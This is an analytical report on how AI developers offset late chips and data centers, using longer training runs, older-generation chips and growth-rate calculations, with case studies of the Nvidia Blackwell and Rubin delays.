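# How AI developers keep training compute growing when chips and data centers arrive late

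## What does a late chip or data center cost a training run?

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. The usual unit is the FLOP (floating-point operation), a single addition or multiplication. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, so people who forecast AI progress closely track how fast training compute grows.

Training compute has kept growing even though the hardware it needs often arrives late. Chip makers miss their dates for new generations of chips, and data centers wait for power lines, permits or cooling equipment. A developer that is short of new hardware can train for longer, buy more chips of an older generation, spread one run over several data centers, rent capacity, or take chips from other work. Whether any of these is enough depends on how much compute the delay took away. A six-month delay can reduce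 the compute a developer was counting on by about half, or by only about a fifth, depending on what is late.

### The four factors of training compute

Forecasters mostly track the main training run, the one that produces a developer's largest released model, as distinct from experiments and from serving customers. Its compute is the product of four numbers:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilization × running time

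Peak speed is the maximum rate the chip's maker advertises. Utilization is the share of that rate a run achieves, which is always well below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), a study of 500 large AI systems, assumed 40% utilization to calculate how much hardware the largest runs had needed.

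Take a run on 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 40% utilization for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), the run performs

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

xAI's Colossus, the world's leading data center in March 2025, had 200,000 chips of this class. At the same utilization, it would perform about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the same 100 days, twenty times as much. Because newer chips are faster, analysts often measure a mixed collection of chips in H100-equivalents, each equal to the peak speed of one H100.

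The chips in a training run split the data. Each chip, or each group of chips that together holds one copy of the model, processes its own portion and calculates how the model's parameters should change. The chips then average their results, update every copy in the same way and start the next step. Because the chips must exchange results at every step, they need fast connections, and one slow chip can delay all the others.

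Training compute is the product of four factors, so a developer with half the planned chips can in principle reach the same total by running them for twice as long. Every way of coping with late hardware makes up for a shortfall in one factor by increasing another.

### How fast the factors grow

The research organization Epoch AI estimates in its *Trends in AI* dashboard (2026, updated in November) that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, compute doubles every 5.2 months, and it has increased roughly 10,000-fold since 2020. A delay counts as a loss relative to this trend.

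Some of the growth in training compute comes from longer training runs, which don't require new hardware. In an analysis of 38 frontier models, Epoch AI found that runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year (90% confidence interval of 1.3 to 1.5). If compute grows fivefold each year, hardware has to supply the remaining factor of about 3.6 (5 divided by 1.4), through more chips, faster chips and perhaps slightly better utilization.

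Other measurements are close to 3.6, mostly a little below it. Pilz and colleagues estimated that the computing speed needed for the largest training runs grew 3.4 times a year between 2019 and 2025. The largest company-owned systems grew 3.0 times a year, but the difference between the two rates was not statistically significant. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is growth of about 3.3 times a year. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows more slowly, at about 2.5 times a year. If both rates hold, the largest runs are taking a growing share of the world's new chips.

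A new chip generation increases the speed of each chip. Pilz and colleagues found that speed per chip in the leading AI supercomputers grew by a factor of about 1.6 a year, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 1.7. The number of chips grew at the same rate. Speed per chip grew faster in these systems than in AI chips generally (1.38 times a year at 16-bit precision), probably because the leading systems use the leading chips.

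Speed per chip may have grown more slowly than 1.6 times a year. Epoch AI broke down the growth in training compute since 2018 and estimated that speed per chip grew 1.41 times a year, the number of chips 1.69 times and running time 1.53 times. Utilization grew about 1.1 times a year, but only 22 models had figures for it. When the same analysis started from 2017, the estimate for speed per chip was 1.6. These estimates draw on different sets of models and machines, and their product does not exactly match 3.6. Because 1.6 is at the upper end of the estimates for chip speed, using it may somewhat overstate how much compute a training run loses when a chip generation is late.

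### Late chips in 2026

When a chip generation is late, the developer can still fill its data centers with chips already on sale. The number of chips still grows, but without the new generation's improvement in speed per chip.

Most such reports in 2026 concerned Nvidia's Rubin generation, the successor to Blackwell, which was itself delayed in 2024. Nvidia sells these chips mainly in racks, which are cabinets of tightly connected chips. The July reports concerned a rack called Kyber, designed to hold 144 of the Rubin Ultra chips planned for 2027. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Kyber was delayed by more than 12 months, into 2028, according to The News International's *Nvidia's next-generation AI servers reportedly delayed until 2028* (2026). James (2026), in *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*, added that SemiAnalysis blamed a circuit board in the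 middle of the rack, and that Nvidia had dropped a stopgap design after customers objected.

Nvidia denied the Kyber report. Suppliers in Taiwan expected little effect on the company's chip roadmap (Tu, *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact*, 2026). On July 15 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told reporters in Tokyo that claims of manufacturing delays were "not true" (Hsiao, *Jensen refutes Vera Rubin's delay*, 2026). He was defending Vera Rubin, the system due in 2026. He did not address the Kyber rumor (Shilov, *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*, 2026).

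Huang was largely right about Vera Rubin. Nvidia announced on November 17 that the 72-chip version had shipped, and it brought in $20 billion in its first quarter of sales, as Shilov reported in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Colette Kress, who became interim chief executive after Huang resigned that month, said in the same announcement that "our roadmap is on track". It is too early to know whether Huang was right about Kyber, which is due in 2027 or 2028.

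Even if SemiAnalysis is right, a late rack is a milder problem than a late chip. Nvidia could still sell Rubin Ultra in its current, smaller rack. Developers would get the faster chips without the tighter wiring, so utilization would probably be somewhat lower.

There is also evidence of a smaller slip in Rubin deliveries. In late November the investment bank Nomura cut its forecast of 2026 shipments of Rubin and Rubin Ultra chips by 19%, from about 2.02 million to 1.63 million. 杨 (2026), in *受零部件缺货影响，野村下调Rubin出货目标19%*, attributed the cut to the pace of the changeover between products and to shortages of memory and other components, with some racks moving from the end of 2026 into early 2027. Nomura cut its forecast for 72-chip racks, a format that Blackwell and Rubin share, only from 62,000 to 60,000. It now expects 75,000 racks in 2027, a figure also reported in EconoTimes' *Nomura Shifts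 Nvidia Rubin Deliveries to 2027 as SpaceX Plans Compute Expansion* (2026). A large cut in Rubin chips with little change in racks is what one would expect if buyers take Blackwell while they wait.

### Late sites in 2026

A site is one data center campus with its own buildings, power supply and internal network. If the grid connection or the cooling is late, no chips can run there, whichever ones the developer has bought. The developer loses all the new capacity, including both the extra chips and their extra speed.

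Late data centers seem to be the more common problem. The energy-data company Currence surveyed 777 announced data centers larger than 50 megawatts (Patrizio, 2026, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*). Developers had scheduled about 16 gigawatts to start up in 2026, and Currence expected 30% to 50% of that capacity not to be running by the end of the year. More than a quarter of the capacity expected in 2025 was late.

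The range for 2026 looks generous given Currence's numbers. Only about 5 of the 16 gigawatts were under construction. The other 11, nearly 70% of the total, showed no visible progress, and data centers of this kind typically take 12 to 18 months to build. Unless the survey missed a good deal of work, most of those 11 gigawatts could not open in 2026.

In June, builders had started on only half of the US data center capacity due in 2026, according to data from the bank Jefferies in ServerNews' *В США начали строить лишь половину ЦОД* (2026). *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓* (정, 2026) cites a Financial Times story that at least 47 large US projects had been delayed, withdrawn or refused during the year. Power and permit problems were also delaying some sites of Stargate, the building program of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank.

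State regulators blocked a gas pipeline that was to supply Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico. Oracle responded with a force majeure notice, which protects a company from liability for events outside its control. The Week's *Data centers* (2026) describes the case and cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that only half of planned data center capacity may materialize in the near term.

These figures cover announced projects, including many that companies never had the money or electricity for. Almost half of the US pipeline belongs to first-time developers. The few companies that train the largest models may well do better than average, since they can afford the sites that are furthest along. The surveys also measure how much capacity is late but not how many months late it is, which forecasters need to know.

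### From months of delay to lost compute

Suppose that the part of the hardware that is late would normally grow by a factor of g each year. If it arrives d months behind schedule, then at any given moment the developer has what it should have had d months earlier. The shortfall, meaning the factor by which available compute falls below the trend, is therefore

shortfall = g^(d/12)

For a late site, g is 3.6, the yearly growth of all hardware together. A six-month delay causes a shortfall of 3.6^0.5, or a factor of about 1.9, which leaves the developer with 53% of the compute it would have had on trend. For a late chip generation, g is 1.6, so the same delay causes a shortfall of a factor of 1.26 and leaves 79%. A chip generation would have to be more than 16 months late to reduce compute as much as a site that is six months late.

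The formula can also convert the survey results into months of delay. A developer on the trend multiplies its capacity by 3.6 over a year, so for every unit it starts with, it plans to add 2.6. If 30% of the addition fails to arrive by the end of the year, the developer has 2.8 units instead of 3.6. It is short by a factor of 1.28, the same loss as a delay of about 2.3 months. If half fails to arrive, the factor is 1.57, equivalent to about 4.2 months. So if the leading developers' own sites slipped as often as Currence expects sites in general to slip, the effect would resemble everything arriving two to four months late. That is enough to matter, but much less alarming than a headline about half of all capacity.

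A constant delay does not slow growth. If every site opens six months late, capacity still multiplies by 3.6 each year, but it reaches each level six months later than planned. Growth slows only while delays are getting longer. If sites slipped by two more months each year, for example, capacity would grow by 3.6^(10/12), or about 2.9 times a year. A forecaster therefore has reason to lower the projected growth rate when delays are lengthening, but only to shift the projection later after a one-time slip.

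The formula assumes smooth progress, but chips improve in jumps. Epoch AI found that AI chips' performance per dollar hardly moved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Blackwell took over most new spending. Suppose a new generation is due every two years and is 2.6 times faster than the last (1.6 × 1.6). If one generation arrives six months late, a developer that planned to use only the new chips falls short of its planned compute by a factor of 2.6 for those six months and has no shortfall for the other eighteen. The geometric average over the two years is 1.26, which matches the formula. But a developer whose main run falls in those six months takes the full loss, while one that starts a little later loses nothing. A delay to a single large site has the same uneven effect, so the formula can be well off in either direction for any particular run. It works better for the trend across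 several developers.

A shortfall in capacity also does not have to reduce the main training run. Pilz and colleagues estimate that between 2019 and 2025, the largest company-owned systems were about ten times as fast as the largest training runs required, not counting the experiments that precede a run.

### How many months a gain can buy

Each way of coping with a delay raises the compute available to the main run by some factor, the gain. A gain exactly covers a delay when it equals the shortfall. Setting gain = g^(d/12), taking logarithms and solving for d gives the slack, the number of months of delay that the gain can absorb before compute falls below the trend:

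slack = 12 × ln(gain) / ln(g)

| Gain | Slack for a late site (g = 3.6) | Slack for a late chip generation (g = 1.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3.8 months | 10.4 months |
| 2 | 6.5 months | 17.7 months |
| 3 | 10.3 months | 28.0 months |

A developer that can double its compute by other means can therefore offset a site delay of about half a year or a chip delay of nearly a year and a half. The largest entry for chips, 28 months, is only a rough guide because another chip generation would normally be due by then.

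Tripling a compute gain does not triple the delay it can cover, because the compute trend keeps rising while the developer waits. When separate gains are independent, they multiply, and the months they cover add up. A 1.5-fold gain covers 3.8 months and a 2-fold gain covers 6.5 months, so together they give a 3-fold gain that covers 10.3 months.

The slack depends a good deal on the growth rate. If speed per chip grows 1.41 times a year, Epoch AI's lower figure, a twofold gain covers a chip delay of about 24 months instead of 18. For sites, if growth is 3.0 times a year, the rate of the leading company-owned systems, the same gain covers a delay of 7.6 months instead of 6.5. The 6.5 months is based on growth of 3.6 times a year, which is enough only if training runs keep getting longer every year. If they stopped getting longer, hardware would have to supply the entire fivefold growth, and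 a doubling of compute would cover a site delay of only 5.2 months.

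## How much can a longer training run make up?

The simplest response to late hardware is to train for longer on the chips that have already arrived. This requires no purchases or new buildings, and little change to the training software. Training compute grows in proportion to the length of the run, so extending a four-month run to eight months doubles the compute.

No physical limit prevents a two-year training run, but developers end runs sooner because chips and algorithms improve quickly and a later start lets them use the better versions. At some point, another month of training adds less than starting a month later would have. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022), an analysis for Epoch AI, calculates when a run reaches that point.

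### The best length for a run

Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and a fixed release date, T. It has to choose the date S on which it buys chips and starts training. The amount of computing that a dollar's worth of chips performs in a year improves steadily, so for chips bought at date S it is H₀e^(rS), where H₀ is the starting level and r is the yearly rate of improvement. The run lasts T − S years. Each dollar therefore buys a total of

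F(S) = H₀e^(rS) × (T − S).

A later start raises the first factor and lowers the second. The total is largest where the derivative is zero:

dF/dS = H₀e^(rS) × [r(T − S) − 1] = 0, which gives T − S = 1/r.

If chips improve at a rate of r per year, the best length for a training run is 1/r years, whatever the budget or release date. Each day's delay in starting improves the chips by the same small percentage, but it also shortens the run by a day, which matters much more in a 30-day run than in a 300-day one. The two effects cancel when the run lasts 1/r years.

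Better algorithms enter the formula in the same way as better chips. If a new training method reaches the same capability with a third of the compute, the developer is as well off as if it had three times the compute. Researchers call compute adjusted for this *effective compute*. The two rates of improvement add up, so r is the sum of their natural logarithms. In its 2025 update of the analysis, Epoch AI assumed that the computing a dollar buys grows 1.35 times a year and that algorithms become 3 times as efficient:

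r = ln 1.35 + ln 3 = 0.30 + 1.10 = 1.40

1/r ≈ 0.71 years, or 8.6 months

Other lengths can be compared with this optimum by putting them into the same formula, with the release date held fixed.

| Length of run | Effective compute, relative to the best length |
|---|---|
| 4 months | 80% |
| 6 months | 94% |
| 8.6 months | 100% |
| 12 months | 94% |
| 18 months | 70% |

Training runs of six months to a year all come within about 6% of the best result, so 8.6 months is a soft limit. A developer short of hardware can exceed it by a few months with little loss.

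The limit also applies only to effective compute. Raw training compute, which the compute trend measures, keeps rising as runs extend well past the limit. Without algorithmic progress, the best length for a run would be 40 months. So a developer could set a record for training compute with a two-year run, but a rival with the same budget that started 15 months later would release a better model on the same day.

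### Why the estimates range from months to years

The 2022 analysis did not produce a single answer. The result depended on what the developer could expect to improve while it waited.

| What improves with time | Best length at the 2022 rates |
|---|---|
| Chips | 3.6 years |
| Chips and algorithms | 1.2 years |
| Chips and the developer's budget | 9.1 months |
| Chips, budget and algorithms | 6.5 months |
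| Chips, budget and algorithms, with chips added during the run | 10.2 months |

Chips alone improve slowly, so they give little reason to wait. Budgets were growing much faster, at about 2.8 times a year, and a developer that waits for a bigger budget can start with a much bigger cluster. (Parts of the 2022 text still give a lower bound of 2.5 months. Sevilla and colleagues corrected that figure to 6.5 in 2023.)

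The 2025 update used the second scenario, chips and algorithms, and the answer fell from 1.2 years to 8.6 months. Almost all of the change came from a higher estimate of algorithmic progress. The 2022 calculation relied on an older estimate by Hernandez and Brown that efficiency in image recognition had improved 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7 times a year. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* found that language models had improved faster, with the compute needed for a given level of performance halving about every eight months, equivalent to efficiency growing 2.8 times a year. The rate for chips hardly changed, from 1.32 to 1.35 times a year.

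Algorithmic progress is also the least certain number in the calculation. Epoch AI allowed for a rate of 2 to 6 times a year, which is the main reason its confidence interval for the limit runs from 6.1 to 14.2 months. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times a year and a best guess of 10, which would bring the limit down to 4.6 months. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* has the highest of these estimates, which would imply a limit of 2.7 months.

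The higher figures are probably the wrong ones to use here. By starting early, a developer forgoes only the improvements it can't introduce once the run is under way. The best guess of 10 times a year includes post-training, the later stage in which developers refine a model's behavior, and they can use the newest post-training methods however long ago the main run began. Much of the rest seems to come from better data, which developers can also change partway through. MIRI's figure describes how little compute a new model needs to match a level that other models have already reached, which is easier than advancing the frontier.

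Algorithms also may not improve at a fixed rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compares transformers, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. In its experiments, the advantage of transformers grew with the amount of compute. Innovations whose advantage grows in this way accounted for close to 90% of the efficiency gains up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. If so, much of the progress came from developers getting more out of a few old inventions as they scaled up, and a developer that starts today already has those. In the Epoch AI essay, the same evidence gives an improvement of 2.23 times a year at a scale of 10²³ FLOP, which would put the limit at about 11 months. Epoch AI's assumption of 3 times a year is a reasonable middle value, but the limit could easily be two or three months off in either direction.

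### How long runs last in practice

Epoch AI found that training runs have become 1.4 times longer each year among models that ranked in the top five by compute when they came out. If that trend continues, runs will reach the 8.6-month limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. The same trend implies a typical length of 4 months in early 2025 and about 7.5 months in December 2026.

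Most training runs whose lengths are public are much shorter. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists the number of chips and total chip-hours for several open models. Dividing the chip-hours by the number of chips gives the length of each run. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open American model, gives the run length in days.

| Model | Chips | Length of run |
|---|---|---|
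| GPT-4 | not public | 90 to 100 days |
| DeepSeek V3 | 2,048 H800 | about 57 days |
| Apertus-70B | 4,096 H200 | about 61 days |
| Olmo 3 32B | 512, later 1,024 H100 | about 56 days, including 9 of post-training |
| MAI-Base-1 | 8,192 GB200 | about 21 days |

The GPT-4 figure is from Lee (2025), *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*. The last row is for Microsoft's 2026 base model. The training time field in Microsoft AI's *MAI Thinking 1 Model Card* is blank, but Microsoft's technical report includes figures on time lost to failures. The technical notes *MAI-1* use these figures to infer a total of 510 hours.

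These short runs don't refute the trend, because apart from GPT-4 the models are small by frontier standards. By the usual rule of thumb (six operations per active parameter per token), MAI-Base-1 took about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and DeepSeek V3 about half that. Running 10,000 H100s for 100 days provides several times as much compute. Lee calculated that one Microsoft site in Atlanta already had the computing power for 23 runs of GPT-4's size every month. A developer with that many chips has no need to train such a model for long, so long runs make sense mainly for developers that want more compute than their chips can deliver quickly.

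The length of the training run is usually not public for the largest models of 2026. OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra came from its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 chips at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman confirmed the number of chips but would not discuss the model's internal details. Neither account gives the length of the run, so outsiders can't tell whether it lasted four months or 7.5 months, although the longer run would have used nearly twice the compute. The 7.5-month figure is therefore an extrapolation from older models, and individual runs vary widely around the trend. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the trend length was only about two months, but GPT-4 had taken three.

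Developers may not choose run lengths in the way the theory assumes. In 2023 a student mentored by Epoch AI's researchers tested the theory against 95 training runs. If developers were trading time against better chips, they should mostly have trained on recent ones, but the average run used a chip that was 2.5 years old and delivered about half as much computing per dollar as the best one on sale. Within a given year, developers with longer runs should also have had slightly worse chips, since they would have bought them earlier, but the student found no such pattern. Several researchers told the student that they didn't plan around future hardware because big jumps in chip performance are too hard to predict.

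This is good evidence that the theory doesn't describe how people plan, but much weaker evidence against the limit itself. A developer that wants its model out quickly will train for less than 1/r, and one that ignores the question may train for almost any length of time below that. The longest run in the data lasted six months, which exceeded only the strictest version of the limit, 5.4 months at the rates then assumed. The student reasonably concluded that the limits remained plausible even though the reasoning behind them didn't match practice.

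The student also found that longer runs got far more computing out of each dollar, but this finding deserves less weight as evidence that developers were stopping too early. The student charged the full price of the chips to a single run, which makes a one-week run look very wasteful even if the developer uses the same chips for other things over the next three years.

If chips keep their value after the run, a developer loses less by buying many of them shortly before the deadline and training briefly. Renting chips has the same effect, and Sevilla and colleagues don't expect their model to apply to a renter that needs only a small part of the available capacity. They add that hardware failures and uncertainty about future progress also favor shorter runs. Most of the factors left out of the model therefore suggest a limit below 8.6 months.

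### Adding chips during a run

So far we have assumed that a developer uses the same chips for the whole run, but it can also stop the run, save the model's parameters and the other data needed to continue training, and resume on a larger cluster. The Olmo 3 team did this, training on 512 chips for about 9.5 days and then on 1,024 for another 35. The same work would have taken about 80 days on 512 chips alone, instead of 44.5.

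A late site does considerably less harm if the developer can add its chips to a run already under way. Suppose a developer plans a six-month run that depends on a new site to double its capacity, and the site opens four months late. On the existing chips alone, the run would take twelve months. If the developer starts on those chips and adds the new ones when they arrive, it does two months' worth of planned work in the first four months and the remaining four months' worth in the next four. The run finishes after eight months, only two months late. This works only if the new chips can exchange data with the old ones quickly enough to train the same model.

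Adding chips during a run also increases the best length for it. A growing budget is no longer a reason to wait, since the developer can start now and buy more chips as the money comes in. Sevilla and colleagues showed that when only chips and budgets are considered, the best length goes back up from 9.1 months to 3.6 years. Epoch AI left rising budgets out of its 2025 update partly for this reason.

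That was too generous, because a developer can add chips during a run more easily than it can replace the basic algorithm. In a cluster that keeps growing, most of the computing happens toward the end, on an algorithm chosen at the beginning. Sevilla and colleagues added this case to their analysis in May 2026. They assumed that the algorithm is fixed at the start, and found that the best length L then satisfies

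(1 + a/(b + h)) × hL + ab/(b + h)² × (e^((b + h)L) − 1) = 1,

where h, b and a are the yearly rates for chips, budget and algorithms. At the 2022 rates, L is 10.2 months. With Epoch AI's 2025 rates and total hardware growth of 3.6 times a year, it is about 6.7 months.

If the longest worthwhile run is 6.7 months, a frontier run of 7.5 months is slightly too long, and extending it would not help. But developers can make some algorithmic changes partway through a run, which raises the limit back toward 8.6 months. That estimate is better known and convenient for calculating slack, though it is probably toward the high end for a developer whose cluster is growing.

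### How much delay a longer run absorbs

The delay that a longer run can offset depends almost entirely on how long the run would have been anyway. Extending a four-month run to the 8.6-month limit multiplies its compute by 2.15, enough to offset a site delay of about seven months. Extending a 7.5-month run to the same limit multiplies its compute by only 1.15, which offsets little more than one month. Epoch AI's interval for the limit runs from 6.1 to 14.2 months. The 7.5-month run could offset no delay at the low end and about six months at the high end.

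A late chip generation raises the limit. If no better chip will be on sale before the release date, waiting brings only better algorithms. Then r is just ln 3, or 1.10, and the best length is about 11 months. It may be slightly shorter, because existing chips can still get cheaper.

| What is late | Change in length | Gain | Slack | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site | 4 to 8.6 months | 2.15 | 7.2 months | 4.6 months |
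| Site | 7.5 to 8.6 months | 1.15 | 1.3 months | 1.1 months |
| Chip generation | 4 to 10.9 months | 2.73 | 25.6 months | 6.9 months |
| Chip generation | 7.5 to 10.9 months | 1.46 | 9.6 months | 3.4 months |

A longer training run can make up for a longer delay in chips than in data centers, mainly because each month of delay to a chip generation removes less compute. However, a 25.6-month delay would overlap with the next generation.

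When new chips are only a little late, waiting for them can be better than starting on old ones. If performance per dollar improves 1.35 times a year, a new generation is about 1.8 times better after two years. A developer with 8.6 months until its deadline would then get more compute by waiting, as long as the new chips arrive within about four months. If the delay is longer, starting on the old chips is better, assuming the developer can't switch during the run.

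If a longer run starts on the planned date, the model comes out later than planned. If the developer whose site is 7.2 months late waits for the site and then trains for four months as planned, it finishes 7.2 months behind schedule. If it starts on time with its existing chips and trains for 8.6 months, it reaches the same training compute 4.6 months behind schedule, 2.6 months sooner than if it had waited. For the run that was planned to last 7.5 months, starting on time saves less than a week compared with waiting.

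A forecaster who tracks training compute by release date should use these smaller numbers, unless the developer can start training early. An early start avoids a later release, but it normally means a smaller cluster and older algorithms. The cluster will be nearly as large only if the developer's capacity has been flat for a while, as it may be when a single large site accounts for most of the planned growth.

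A delay of 4.6 months is a serious disadvantage in a competitive market. If the compute trend holds, the largest training runs grow by a factor of 1.85 in that time, so a model that would have matched the frontier comes out with about half the compute of its newest rivals. For comparison, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail closed ones by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. A developer that finishes 4.6 months late loses about two-thirds or more of a lead that size. The longer run also occupies the cluster, which could train three four-month models in a year but only one 8.6-month model, with some time left over.

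A developer can roughly double the length of its training runs only once. Keeping later runs at 8.6 months instead of 4 continues to offset the original delay, but it doesn't offset further hardware delays.

The compute trend also already includes part of the gain from longer runs, because runs have been lengthening each year. The trend length for May 2027 is 8.6 months, so a developer that goes from 7.5 months to 8.6 by then has only kept up with the trend and has not made up for any late hardware.

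Once training runs stop getting longer, compute will grow only as fast as hardware does, even if all the hardware arrives on time. This would slow the trend as much as if hardware delays grew by about three months every year. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs, and at more recent rates the share is about a fifth.

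## Can more chips of an older generation replace the late ones?

A developer whose new chips are late can buy more of the previous generation to make up for the lower speed of each chip. Unlike a longer training run, this doesn't delay the release, but it takes more money, power and floor space for the same compute. The main test of this came in 2024 and 2025, when Nvidia's Blackwell chips were late and some buyers bought older Hopper chips instead.

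### The Blackwell delay

Nvidia's announcement of Blackwell in March 2024 initially gave buyers a reason to hold off on Hopper. In May the Financial Times reported that Amazon had paused its orders for Grace Hopper, which combines a Hopper chip with a conventional processor, to wait for the Blackwell version. Amazon disputed the report and said it had only moved one supercomputer project to the newer chip. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon hits pause on Nvidia Grace Hopper superchip orders* notes that Amazon still offered Nvidia's H100, the main Hopper chip, to its cloud customers.

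In early August, The Information reported that a design flaw would delay Blackwell by three months or more. Large shipments would slip to the first quarter of 2025 (Wong, 2024, *Nvidia's upcoming AI chips reportedly face delay of 3 months or more*). Large clusters usually take another three months to set up, so buyers could no longer expect Blackwell data centers to be running in that quarter. Data Center Dynamics lists the affected orders. Google had ordered more than 400,000 GB200s, the version of Blackwell that Nvidia sells in liquid-cooled racks of 72, for well over $10 billion. Meta had a $10 billion order, and Microsoft had expected 55,000 to 65,000 of the chips to be ready for OpenAI by the first quarter.

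The flaw was in how Blackwell's parts fit together. Each chip has two large pieces of silicon, called dies, and several stacks of memory. They sit on a shared base, where tiny silicon bridges carry signals between them. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, had never used this packaging method in high volume. *Nvidia's Blackwell Reworked* (Patel, Chu and Nishball, 2024) explains that the materials expand by different amounts when heated, which can warp the package, and that the bridges need very precise placement. It also reports rumors that Nvidia had to redesign the bridges and the top metal layers of the dies.

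Nvidia confirmed part of this on August 28. It had changed Blackwell's mask, the stencil used to print the circuits, to get more working chips from each wafer (Fortune, 2024). Jensen Huang said the chip needed no functional changes. The length of the delay depends on whether one counts the first samples or the production ramp as the start of shipping. According to Quartz, Huang had said in May that Blackwell would start shipping in Nvidia's second fiscal quarter, which ended in July. Nvidia shipped samples that quarter, but the production ramp began only in the fourth, which ran from November to January.

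Hopper chips filled some of the gap. Wccftech quotes Nvidia as saying it expected Hopper shipments to rise in the second half of its fiscal year. The server maker Supermicro offered customers liquid-cooled H200s, which are Hopper chips with more memory. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia partners indirectly confirm Blackwell B200 GPU delay* reports that Supermicro's chief executive told investors the delay shouldn't affect the company much.

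Once Blackwell chips were shipping, a second problem appeared. The first racks overheated and the connections between chips were unreliable, according to Bajwa (2025), in *Nvidia's biggest customers delaying orders of latest AI racks, The Information reports*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had denied earlier reports of overheating. Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta had each ordered at least $10 billion worth of racks, and all four cut some of their orders. Some customers decided to wait for a later version, and others planned to buy older chips. Microsoft had intended to install at least 50,000 Blackwell chips at a site in Phoenix, but OpenAI asked it for older Hopper chips instead. This is the clearest known case of a leading developer choosing older chips over late ones, though the account comes from a single outlet's unnamed sources.

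For training, the delay lasted longer than the shipping dates suggest. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) reported in August 2025 that nobody had yet completed a large training run on GB200 racks. The software was immature, and the copper wiring that links the chips in a rack kept failing. A developer that had planned to start such a run at the end of March 2025 was therefore at least five months behind. The frontier runs of that period used Hopper chips or Google's own chips.

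### How many old chips equal a new one?

Chip makers often quote two peak speeds, and the higher one assumes that half of the numbers in a calculation are zeros that the chip can skip. Large training runs generally don't work that way, so the lower, "dense" speed is the relevant one. Nvidia's datasheet implies a dense speed of 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second for an H100 at 8-bit precision. For the B200, the Blackwell chip in ordinary eight-chip servers, Exxact lists 4.5 × 10¹⁵. That makes the B200 2.27 times as fast, and the ratio is about the same at 16-bit precision. Matching 100,000 B200s in peak speed therefore takes about 227,000 H100s.

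| | 100,000 B200s | H100s with the same peak speed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 100,000 | 227,000 | 2.3 |
| Power, chips only | 100 MW | 159 MW | 1.6 |
| Power, whole servers | 179 MW | about 290 MW | 1.6 |
| Space in racks | 125,000 units | 227,000 units | 1.8 |
| Large dies | 200,000 | 227,000 | 1.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 18 million GB | 18 million GB | 1.0 |

The power and space figures come from the eight-chip servers that Nvidia sells under its own name. The B200 server draws up to 14.3 kilowatts and takes up 10 rack units, each 1.75 inches high. The H100 server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts and takes up 8 units.

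Prices are easier to compare for the GB200, which runs slightly faster than the B200 and matches 2.53 H100s. In mid-2025, an H100 cost a large cloud company about $31,000 including networking and storage, and a GB200 about $54,000, based on Patel and Nishball's prices per server and rack. Buying 100,000 GB200s would have cost $5.4 billion, while the 253,000 H100s needed to match them would have cost $7.9 billion, 46% more. Including electricity and other running costs, a GB200 cost about 1.6 times as much to own as an H100, so the same compute cost nearly 60% more on H100s.

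Replacing each new chip takes even more old ones if the new generation can use a number format that the old one lacks. Storing numbers in fewer bits lets a chip do more operations per second but makes rounding errors larger. Blackwell's B200 can calculate with 4-bit numbers, reaching 9 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. Hopper has no 4-bit arithmetic and would have to do the same work at 8 bits, so matching 100,000 B200s would take about 455,000 H100s. Likewise, the A100 lacked the 8-bit floating-point format of its successor, the H100.

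The difference in formats has mattered less in practice than those peak speeds suggest. Patel and colleagues found in 2024 that most or all customers of neoclouds, companies that mainly rent out AI chips, still trained at 16 bits even though their H100s could use 8. In a benchmark at the end of that year, H100s achieved 54% utilization at 16 bits but only 39.5% at 8 bits, so switching to 8 bits made training about 1.5 times as fast, rather than twice as fast. A developer whose training method depends on 4-bit arithmetic would still have trouble going back to Hopper.

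Utilization also improves as a chip's software matures, so the older generation has an advantage in the new one's early months. In Patel and Nishball's benchmark, 128 H100s training a model of GPT-3's size at 16 bits rose from 34% utilization in January 2024 to 54% in December from software updates alone. A B200 that started at 34% when the H100 had reached 54% would be worth only 1.4 H100s. Nvidia, however, projected that its B200 server would train three times as fast as its H100 server in a cluster of 32,768 chips. An exchange rate of 2.27 H100s per B200 is a reasonable middle value, but the rate was probably lower in the months when Blackwell was late.

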